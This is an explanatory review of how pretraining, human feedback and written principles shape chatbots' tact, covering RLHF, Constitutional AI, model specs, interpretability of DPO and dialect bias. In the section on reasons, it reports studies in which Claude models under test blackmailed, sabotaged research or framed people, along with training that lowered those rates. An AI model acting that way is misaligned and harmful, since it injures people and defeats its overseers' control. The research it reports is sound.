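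The result is weaker evidence against RLHF than it looks, because LIMA and DaVinci003 were built on different base models. Human judgments also shaped LIMA's training data. Zhou and colleagues took answers from Stack Exchange only if users had voted them up to a score of at least ten. They selected Reddit answers by hand, because the ones with the most votes tended to be jokes or trolling, which suit Reddit but not an assistant. LIMA answered only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, and it was more likely to go wrong when the user's bad intentions were implied rather than stated.

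Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the hypothesis token by token. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that tuning promoted most included "Hello", "Thank", "However", "sorry" and other words used in refusals, while the facts in the answers mostly stayed the same.

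Greetings, apologies and refusals are hardly superficial when the subject is appropriateness. Counting changed tokens also understates how much a few of them can affect a reply. Suppose the tuned model answers the bereaved user in sixty tokens, and the base model would have given a low probability only to the first, "I'm". After "I'm", the base model can easily predict "so sorry about your father". The method would record one changed token in sixty, even though that token set the tone of the whole reply. Lin and colleagues did find that the differences were largest near the start of an answer and then shrank.

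Their other experiment is better evidence that the base model already had the ability. They left its weights unchanged and put a general instruction and three sample exchanges, written in a courteous style, before each new request. With this prompt, base models matched or beat versions that their developers had tuned by imitation, and in one case by imitation and RLHF. Three examples are too few to teach manners, but they can show a model which of the manners it has already learned suit the occasion.

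Later work supports part of the hypothesis and corrects the rest. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes giving a base model only the superficial part of what tuning teaches. This was enough to make the model safe and stop toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully tuned one on school mathematics and a test of truthfulness. The hypothesis therefore seems to hold better for polite language than for mathematics, although avoiding abuse takes much less skill than writing a good letter of condolence.

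Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that people had disagreed partly because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". They propose to measure how much information it takes to get a given performance out of a model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

Here θ is the model, T is a task, δ is the score to reach, and P is any program that can use the model. C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches δ on T. The hypothesis is then that many tasks would need a very long program from scratch but need only a short one with a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs from compressed training examples, small patches to the model's weights, or compressed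 prompts.

The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, and for some of them a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained usually took megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. A base model can therefore have an ability that is very hard to elicit until post-training makes it easy. By this measure, the 76 kilobytes needed to store all of InstructGPT's rankings seem less meagre. The comparison is loose, though, because the rankings mean nothing without the prompts and replies they refer to, and none of the three tasks measures tact.

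### How written principles reach the model

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model does much of the raters' work by applying a list of written principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model drafts a reply, such as the brusque one about the phone contract. The engineers then ask it to criticize and rewrite the draft using a principle such as "be considerate without lecturing". They train the model on the rewritten replies as if people had written them. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of replies, and a model acting as judge picks the reply in each pair that better fits a principle. The engineers train a reward model on these choices and then proceed as in RLHF.

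AI judges can be about as reliable as an extra human rater. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same instructions as their crowd workers, it agreed with the workers 78% of the time, and the workers agreed with one another 82% of the time. But the training data leaves out the principle the AI applied. The criticism of the brusque draft helps produce a better reply, but the engineers train the model only on the reply. In the second stage, they keep only the AI judge's choice. The model therefore gets no more explanation than it would from a human rater's choice.

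Rubrics keep a little more information. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some number of points, that a judge (usually another model) applies to a reply. A rubric for the bereaved user might give three points for accurate instructions and one for a brief word of sympathy, and subtract two for unrequested advice about grief. Even if the model receives only the total, it can learn over many replies which features earn points, and length earns none unless it is one of the criteria. But somebody has to write the criteria, and people can't always say what they are responding to.

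Anthropic now also trains models directly on the principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes three steps. First, language models write many documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI follows it, and the model being trained learns to predict this text as it does in pretraining. Second, it learns to answer difficult questions by imitating replies that closely follow the constitution. Third, it goes through reinforcement learning. When the researchers recast the same documents as questions and answers in a chat, the model learned the facts in them less well. The researchers also warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution perfectly without acting on it.

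The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic prefers good judgment to strict rules in most cases and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It gives the example of a model that must always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't help the person. Such a model might conclude that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person in front of it. Anthropic also warns against preachy wording and needless caveats, and in borderline cases it asks Claude to work out "what is and isn't appropriate in context". It cares less about ethical theory than about whether Claude is "intuitively sensitive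 to a wide variety of considerations", which is close to the sense of appropriateness discussed here.

Anthropic deliberately departs from ordinary manners by wanting Claude to be tactful without telling white lies, even the kind people tell about a present they dislike. A rater might well prefer a comforting lie for the widow at the funeral, but Claude should look for something kind that is also true. Anthropic therefore partly decides what is appropriate for Claude, and a model that had learned human usage perfectly from pretraining would still have to learn this exception.

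OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Developers in other countries have begun to publish similar documents (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes tone and style as defaults that context can change without an explicit instruction, with the aim of "context-appropriate warmth and professionalism". Truthfulness is a firmer default, which only an explicit instruction can override. Many of the Spec's examples pair a good reply with a bad one and explain what is wrong with the bad one, whereas Gold's informant would only have labelled each reply good or bad. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the bad reply begins by asking the user to justify the idea ethically.

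OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values and dropped most of its detailed advice on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". One of the values, care, includes following the relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec also distinguishes approval from appropriateness. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

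Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. Bare comparisons have the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because a model can produce the right outputs in training "for unintended reasons". It says deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the written policy before it answers, helps but doesn't solve the problem.

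### What a reason adds to a verdict

A crude rule would be to add sympathy whenever somebody mentions a death, and a considerate rule would be to say what this person would want to hear now. Both predict that the gentle reply about the phone contract will win, so that result can't distinguish them. They make different predictions for the pupil's question about Napoleon, where the crude rule predicts that a sympathetic reply will win and the considerate rule predicts that a plain answer will. If each rule gives its predicted winner an 88% chance, a rater's preference for the plain answer shifts the odds towards the considerate rule by 88 to 12, or about 7 to 1. Two such cases shift them by about 54 to 1.

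Suppose the rater explains why they chose the gentle reply: "She lost him last night, so she'd want a kind word before the paperwork." A rater who followed the considerate rule might give a reason like that half the time, and one who followed the crude rule perhaps once in a hundred. With these made-up but plausible figures, a single explained verdict makes the odds in favor of the considerate rule 50 times higher.

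A model can even use a rater's explanation to correct the rater's verdict. If a rater prefers a sympathetic reply without seeing that the user had asked for no more condolences, the verdict alone teaches a model to offer sympathy anyway. From the explanation, the model could learn that the choice depended on what the user wanted, and the rest of the conversation shows that the rater had this wrong. To use the explanation, the model must already know what the words mean and what grief is like for people, at least as people describe it. Raters may also misreport why they chose as they did.

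Kutasov and colleagues came close to testing this. They put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts by the scores of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, which they attributed to that model's poor grasp of appropriate behaviour in such situations. They then produced new transcripts in which the AI still resisted but more often discussed the ethics of its actions. Training on the best set of these lowered the rate to about 3%.

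In another set of transcripts, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself was never tempted. Three million tokens of these transcripts had the same effect as about 85 million tokens of the explained temptations, a rate of about 1%. As a final step, a Claude model compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this rewrite, the rate was 19%.

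The explained transcripts may also have been better in other ways. The model never trained on bare comparisons, so these results only compare one set of sample replies with another. Explaining what is wrong with blackmail is also easier than explaining what is wrong with a slightly cold letter. A direct test for tact would train two copies of a model on the same thousand pairs of replies to bereaved users, give only one copy the raters' reasons, and then test both on someone who has asked for no more sympathy.

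### Dividing the credit

Language models learn from more than human judgments, though one stage of training relies mostly on them. In that stage, raters compare responses without giving reasons. But the model has already read millions of explanations of why people took offence, and the leading companies now use explicit principles alongside the comparisons.

A chatbot's tact can't be split into a percentage from pretraining and a percentage from human feedback, just as a rectangle's area can't be split between its width and its height. In the idealised formula for preference training, the reward multiplies the probabilities that the starting model supplies. If engineers used the raters' comparisons to train a model that started from random numbers instead of pretraining, it would have no usable replies to choose between. A base model without feedback can often produce a courteous reply, as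 Lin and colleagues showed, but only if someone writes the prompt so that courtesy is the likely continuation.

Pretraining also influences a model's behaviour more than feedback does in situations the feedback didn't cover. Most of the feedback that taught Claude 4 models to behave well came from ordinary chats. When the same models had tools and a goal to pursue, some resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think these models fell back on pretraining and continued the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story about an AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs improved behaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

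A base model has learned how people talk in court, at funerals and in Reddit threads where trolling wins votes, and it will continue text in any of these styles. It has no standing preference for talking as people do at funerals when a stranger mentions a death. Feedback and written principles supply that preference. So if a chatbot does represent which language is appropriate for whom, it probably learned most of that representation in pretraining and got much of its readiness to act on it from feedback.

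## What preference training changes inside the model

If a chatbot gets most of its knowledge of tact from pretraining and much of its tendency to use that knowledge from feedback, there should be evidence of this division inside the model. Researchers can look for it because they can copy a model's internal state at any point, alter it and run the model again.

### What would count as a representation

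If a model has an internal state that represents whether the user needs gentleness, researchers should be able to read that state from the model's activity alone. Before the model had written a word, they could tell the bereaved user with the phone contract from someone who just wants a cheaper one. The state should also affect the reply. Switching it off should make the model brusque with the bereaved user, and switching it on should make it unusually careful with the bargain hunter. A state that researchers could read but that had no effect on the reply would be only a by-product.

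The state should also carry over to new situations. If researchers found it by comparing messages about deaths, it should also appear when the model reads a message about a redundancy or a failed adoption, or a message in Welsh.

Finally, the state must be capable of being wrong, and its errors help to show what it represents. Suppose a user writes "I lost my baby today" about a stolen vintage motorbike. A state that represented a bereaved parent would be wrong, while one that tracked the word "baby" would not, since the word is there. The state representing a bereaved parent should then change when the user's next sentence mentions the insurance.

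### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model holds a list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates the list. Each list is a point in space, and the difference between two points gives a direction. Real models use thousands of numbers per list, but if a model used only two, its lists might average (3, 1) for messages to friends and (1, 2) for messages to officials. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −1), the direction from formal to familiar.

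Probing means training a simple classifier to read some property from these numbers. A linear probe computes

P(message to a friend) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the model's list of numbers, w is a direction, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function again. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5, the average message to a friend gets a probability of 0.92 and the average message to an official gets 0.08. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

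Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. Researchers add a multiple of the direction d to the model's activations x while it is running, giving x + αd. Adding (2, −1) to the official average gives (3, 1), the average for friends, and should make the model write more familiarly. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states that adding a direction that controls a behaviour should cause the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour. Steering often works, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is "unclear precisely why". One popular hypothesis is that models store concepts as directions, which the last layer turns into probabilities for words.

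### How a small model stopped swearing

The best-known study of what preference training does inside a model is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). It examines how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less likely to produce toxic text, meaning insults and obscenities. Training could either remove the components that produce this text or leave them in place and bypass them.

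They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that carried labels of toxic or non-toxic. It classified 94% of held-back comments correctly. They then used the probe's direction to find the neurons responsible. Each neuron of the kind they studied has two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The neuron compares the model's current state x with its key and adds a multiple of its value to the state:

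x becomes x + m·v, where m = g(x · k)

The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones nearly to zero, so the neuron becomes active when the state points along its key. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 neurons whose values were closest to the toxic direction. One made "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" more likely, another did the same for "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and several promoted swear words.

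DPO needs pairs of winners and losers, and no human raters chose these. The researchers had GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once with the probe pushing it towards toxicity, and counted the normal continuation as the winner. They made 24,576 pairs, and training levelled off after about 6,000. An automated tool then scored the toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts:

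| Version of GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| Original, with one toxic neuron's value subtracted | 0.305 |
| Original, with the probe's direction subtracted | 0.245 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with the keys of seven toxic neurons enlarged | 0.458 |

After DPO, the model's most likely continuation of "You are such a piece of" was "work". Yet its weights had hardly changed, and the toxic neurons still had the same keys and values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the model's internal state so that it tended not to match the toxic neurons' keys. To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that even the shifted state would activate them. The toxicity came back in full, showing that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

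Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In the original versions of GPT-2 medium and three larger models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If quietening these neurons explained the effect of DPO, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it does after training. It fell by 24% of that amount in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons of this kind. Roughly half of them moved the state away from toxicity and the other half moved it closer, with a small net reduction.

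The finding that the weights barely move still stands, because the correction concerns only where the change happens. Yang and colleagues also adjusted neurons in the original models according to how they aligned with the toxic direction. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did and required no training, though the edited models did somewhat worse than the DPO models on a measure of text quality. The original models already contained a direction that was sufficient for reducing toxicity.

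A model can avoid toxic words without being tactful. Lee and colleagues subtracted a direction at the last layer, which directly lowers the probability of the words that lie along it, so the method may work like a list of banned words. If someone hears of a death and tells their grieving friend "Oh, shit. I'm coming over", the reply would score badly for toxicity but may be the right thing to say.

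### Directions for tone and character

Formality is closer to what Hymes had in mind. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) describes internal features for informal language that researchers can turn up or down. Adjusting them changed the formality of a model's text in nine languages, including Amharic and Georgian, which were not used to find the features. About 90% of the texts stayed in their original language. Most of the others switched to English, especially when the researchers turned informality up strongly, so the features may partly represent casual English. Even so, this is good evidence that a representation of register can carry over to unfamiliar cases.

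Anthropic's persona vectors apply the same technique to character traits. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The vector is the difference between the model's average activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Engineers can then monitor the trait, or suppress it by steering the model in the opposite direction, which is useful if later training has brought out an unwanted trait. Other researchers have extracted two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, one for each end of the scale, and combined them.

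Adjusting a direction for formality or warmth changes how formal or warm a model's replies are. A sense of appropriateness also requires knowing how formal or warm to be in a given situation. To show that a model has this knowledge, researchers would have to leave the direction alone and find that the model chooses the right level for the friend, the electrician and the probate court. They would also have to find that its replies go wrong in predictable ways when they interfere with whatever mechanism chooses the level.

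*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares tuned models with their base models, so it addresses more directly what training adds. The axis is a direction that separates a chatbot's usual manner from the other characters it can play. Anthropic describes it as closely associated with "helpful, professional human archetypes". The researchers extracted the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base models as those models completed partly written self-descriptions. The steered base models tended to continue in the voice of a helpful person and mentioned religious or spiritual purposes much less often. This orderly effect would be unexpected if post-training had created the axis from nothing. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from human characters already present in the base model, and that post-training adds further associations, such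 as being an AI.

### What reward models respond to

A reward model computes a score from its internal state, so researchers can study which parts of that state affect the score. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the state as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set. Ideally, each feature has one recognizable meaning. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds such a network into the reward model so engineers can trace each score to a small number of features.

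This could help engineers tell a crude rule from one that takes the reader into account when the comparisons fit both. For example, a reward model might prefer the gentle reply about the phone contract because of a feature for phrases of condolence, rather than one for replies that suit a distressed reader. An engineer could see this and correct it before a chatbot learned to exploit it.

*SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from selected features of an existing tuned model, Gemma-2-9b-it. For a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether statements were correct, including one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another concerned jokes and pranks. The paper takes this as evidence that the model has internal judgment mechanisms. The result suggests that a preference score can draw on features that already exist, but the labels only briefly summarize when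 a feature tends to be active. A feature labelled "sympathy", for example, might respond to the reader's distress, or only to the word "sorry".

### Polite about a group, prejudiced about its dialect

A model can also learn what it shouldn't say about people without changing how it judges them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English and never mentioned race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent"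 and "lazy" as descriptions of the speaker. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two texts had the same meaning. A second set used unrelated tweets, since speakers of different dialects often talk about different things.

The researchers tested twelve versions of five models. Given only a defendant's words, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard American English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard American English. The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain the pattern.

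To find out what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. They also used people's ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives when asked about African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| Average favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
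| Top adjectives when shown the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Average favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

(The figure of −0.22 follows the preprint, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The published article omits the minus sign, which doesn't fit its own test statistic.)

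The model's answers about African Americans became much more favourable, but the small change in its associations with the dialect could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback data sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two varieties equally. OpenAI also changed other parts of the training between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

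Newer models still show the prejudice. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. All 19 were less likely to call a text professional in tone if it was in African American English, by 77 percentage points on average. Many workplaces expect standard English, so this gap might reflect that convention rather than prejudice. But all 19 also judged the writers less hireable, by about 30 points, and 16 judged them less intelligent. When Törnberg signalled race by a first name instead, every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. He suggests that developers corrected the kind of discrimination that auditors can easily see.

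Two other studies complicate the contrast between what models say openly and what they associate covertly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven German dialects. GPT-5 Mini got the highest possible bias score for linking dialect writers with a lack of education. Telling the models that a writer used a dialect usually made the bias stronger. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found that naming African American English often had the same effect in three tuned models, especially when a model rated both versions of a text together. Post-training seems to have taught models to be careful about race and names, but much less careful about dialects, even when they are told that a writer uses one.

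These studies all examine outputs. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) also looked inside the models, comparing the base versions of Llama 3 with the post-trained versions. They asked the 70-billion-parameter models whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things. Post-training cut the rate of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. They then asked the models to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would give "black" the negative word half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the post-trained model 91.4%.

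Sun and colleagues ran the internal test on the 8-billion-parameter versions. They copied the model's state for "black" or "white" from a pairing task into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the tuned model, the copied state made "colour" the more likely answer, while in the base model it favoured neither answer by much. But when the pairing task used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's state favoured "race", and more strongly than the base model's did. Post-training had changed when the model applied the concept of race without erasing the concept.

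Sun and colleagues think the tuned model avoids bias only when it recognizes that race is involved. They tested this by replacing its internal state for "black" and "white" with the state from a phrase that was plainly about race, and biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in the early layers. However, some of these pairings may have little to do with attitudes to people. Even when the prompt stated that the words were colours, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model gave "black" the negative word 93.6% of the time, and English has long associated the colour with guilt and menace. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the model interprets an ambiguous word than about how prejudiced it is. That interpretation matters greatly for tact, because a model that misreads a situation will respond in a way that doesn't suit it.

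### New representations or new connections

Preference training might build a representation of appropriateness that the base model lacked, or it might connect representations the model already had, such as those of grief, formality and insult, to its choice of words. Most of the evidence supports the second possibility. GPT-2's toxic neurons were still there after DPO, directions in models without preference training were enough to reproduce DPO's effect, and base models could be made to write in the assistant's manner. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also encourages small changes, and Lee and colleagues suspect this penalty is why the weights changed so little.

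Preference training may form something new in a model even when it changes the weights only slightly. In GPT-2, small changes were enough to cut toxicity by more than half. In Llama 3, post-training did more than filter the output, because it changed how the model interpreted a word in its early layers. The assistant's association with being an AI also seems to have come with post-training.

Part of the difficulty is that a new representation can consist of old ones. Suppose a base model has one direction, u, for a grieving user and another, v, for a user who wants only the facts. After training, the model might be gentle in proportion to (u − v) · x, where x is its activation vector. Whether that counts as a new representation of when to be gentle or a new use of two old ones is partly a matter of definition. Probing the base model won't settle it, because a probe that can recover u · x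 and v · x can also recover their difference, whether or not the base model ever used it. Steering the base model along u − v may also make it gentler, but only because adding u and subtracting v each have their own effect.

It is also hard to say how much human judgments contributed, because the Llama and Gemma models had been through several kinds of post-training, including imitation of sample replies. Lee, Yang and their colleagues isolated the effect of preference training, but the preferences they used came from a machine and concerned toxicity.

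A better test would use a norm that is rare in human writing, such as Anthropic's rule that Claude should comfort people without telling white lies. Researchers could train copies of one base model on people's comparisons between kind lies and kind truths, saving each copy at intervals. They could then look for an internal state that distinguishes the two kinds of reply in situations the raters never saw, such as a bad haircut or a friend's dull novel, and check whether changing that state changes which reply the model gives. If the state already guided the base model's replies before training, training only needed to strengthen its influence. If it began to guide them only during training, the raters' judgments would have helped to form it.

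## How closely trained models match human judgments

A chatbot, like a person, can predict other people's judgments, make its own, and act, and it could be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, an etiquette columnist may know roughly how many of her readers object to phones at funerals, think the objection silly, and still keep her own phone in her bag throughout the service. Researchers can ask a chatbot what most people would think of a remark, ask for its own verdict, or give it a bereaved user and read what it writes. Most studies that compare models with people test prediction or judgment because questionnaires are easy to score, although people who use a chatbot see only its replies.

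### Predicting the average American

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could predict people's average ratings of appropriateness. The 555 scenarios paired 37 everyday behaviours, such as crying, flirting and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers described the scale to GPT-4.5, asked it five times to estimate the average rating for each scenario, and averaged its answers.

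The estimates had an R² of 0.89, which means that they accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings from one scenario to the next. On average they missed by 0.68 points. The researchers then measured how far each participant's own ratings lay from the same averages, and all 555 participants were further off than GPT-4.5. Even with its estimates rounded to whole numbers, the only kind of answer the participants could give, the model beat 553 of them. Three newer models did nearly as well later in 2025:

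| Model | Average error | Participants it beat | Number of people whose averaged ratings would do about as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 4 |

(GPT-5 had the highest R², 0.91, despite its larger average error. It was better than GPT-4.5 at telling which scenarios people find more appropriate than others, but worse at putting the right number on them.)

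The last column gives a rough calculation to help interpret the ranking, which favors the models because they estimated an average while each participant gave a personal view. If the ratings of a scenario follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, which is about what the study's standard errors imply, raters differ from the mean by an average of 2 × √(2/π), or about 1.6 points. This would be true even if every rater knew exactly what all the others thought. For example, someone who doesn't share the common view of eating on buses counts as inaccurate for reporting their own opinion. Averaging several people's ratings cancels out much of this variation. On the same assumption, the average of six people would come about as close as GPT-4.5 did, so its result is impressive, but less so than beating all 555 participants suggests.

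Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed, but they defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared norm and only partly their own taste. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, asked 320 people to estimate the averages, as the models had. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if everyone agreed that a behaviour was right or wrong. So the models' advantage in prediction seems real, though smaller than the original ranking suggests.

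GPT-4.5 estimated the appropriateness of reading in church at 2.73, while the participants' average rating was 6.43. The researchers suggest that the participants were thinking of hymns, prayers and scripture, and that the model's estimate reflected a general idea of reading as a solitary activity that might disturb a service. The model also estimated mumbling at the movies at 1.27, against an average of 4.00, although mumbling is the considerate way to speak in a cinema. In both cases, the word's usual associations seem to have affected the estimate more than the occasion did, yet a sense of appropriateness consists mostly of judging by the occasion. Some newer models did better on particular items and others did worse. For reading in class, GPT-5's estimate was almost exactly right, while Claude Sonnet 4's was more than five points too low.

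The models also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so a user who doubts one chatbot's advice can't rely on another to correct it. The follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates helped little for this reason, while combining models with people helped more.

All these ratings came from Americans. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) extends the comparison to 90 societies, where more than 25,000 people had rated 150 scenarios. The models made societies look more alike than they are. A model that scores very well on American norms could therefore still give a traveller bad advice about norms in other societies.

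The scenarios concern conduct more than wording. They include whether one may talk in a lift, but not what one should say there or to whom. Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from text is enough to acquire such norms, but every model they tested had been through post-training, which usually includes human judgments. Their study therefore can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of feedback. To do that, researchers have to compare a base model with a version of it that has had further training.

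### More human-like after feedback

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues made such a comparison, using a grammatical task that Linzen and colleagues had given to people in 2016. When people are asked to continue "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are", they often choose "are" because the nearby plural distracts them from the singular subject. They rarely make mistakes when both nouns are plural. The researchers gave the same sentence openings to two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. They then looked at the probabilities each model assigned to the two verbs.

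Across nine types of sentence, the base model's pattern of accuracy was almost unrelated to people's, with a correlation of −0.04. For the RLHF-trained model, the correlation was 0.86. Training made the model more human-like partly by making it less accurate. On sentences like the one about the dog with the cats, accuracy fell from 0.97 for the base model to 0.28 for the RLHF-trained model. The base model had difficulty with sentences that people find easy, such as "The dogs who ate the cakes".

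The correlations are based on only nine types of sentence. If these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.97 for the higher correlation and from about −0.69 to 0.64 for the lower one. Both models are also old, and OpenAI never published exactly how it trained text-davinci-003, so something other than RLHF may account for part of the difference. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tentatively suggest that the base model's training text contained such errors but the model seldom produced them, and that raters then unknowingly favoured replies containing them. They doubt that people make the errors for the same reason.

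The task also tests grammar, and a letter of condolence can be tactful even if it contains a wrong verb. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) comes a little closer to testing intuitions about appropriate use. It compares three versions of GPT-3: the original, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained with RLHF. Besides verb agreement, it tests knowledge of everyday events and acceptability judgments. The RLHF version resembled people most, including in its errors. It was also less certain where people disagreed more, as a model meant to share their intuitions should be. But none of the three tasks varies who is speaking to whom.

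### Less human-like after post-training

A much larger comparison suggests the opposite. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript records everything one participant read and did during a session. In one experiment, people pressed one key for real words, such as "seaplane", and another for made-up words, such as "bunkpunk".

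The researchers gave each model these transcripts and noted the probability p that it assigned to what the participant actually did at each point. They turned this into a loss:

loss = −log p

The loss is 0.69 if a model gives the participant's response a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gives it 10%. A model with a low average loss predicts people well, including how often they make mistakes.

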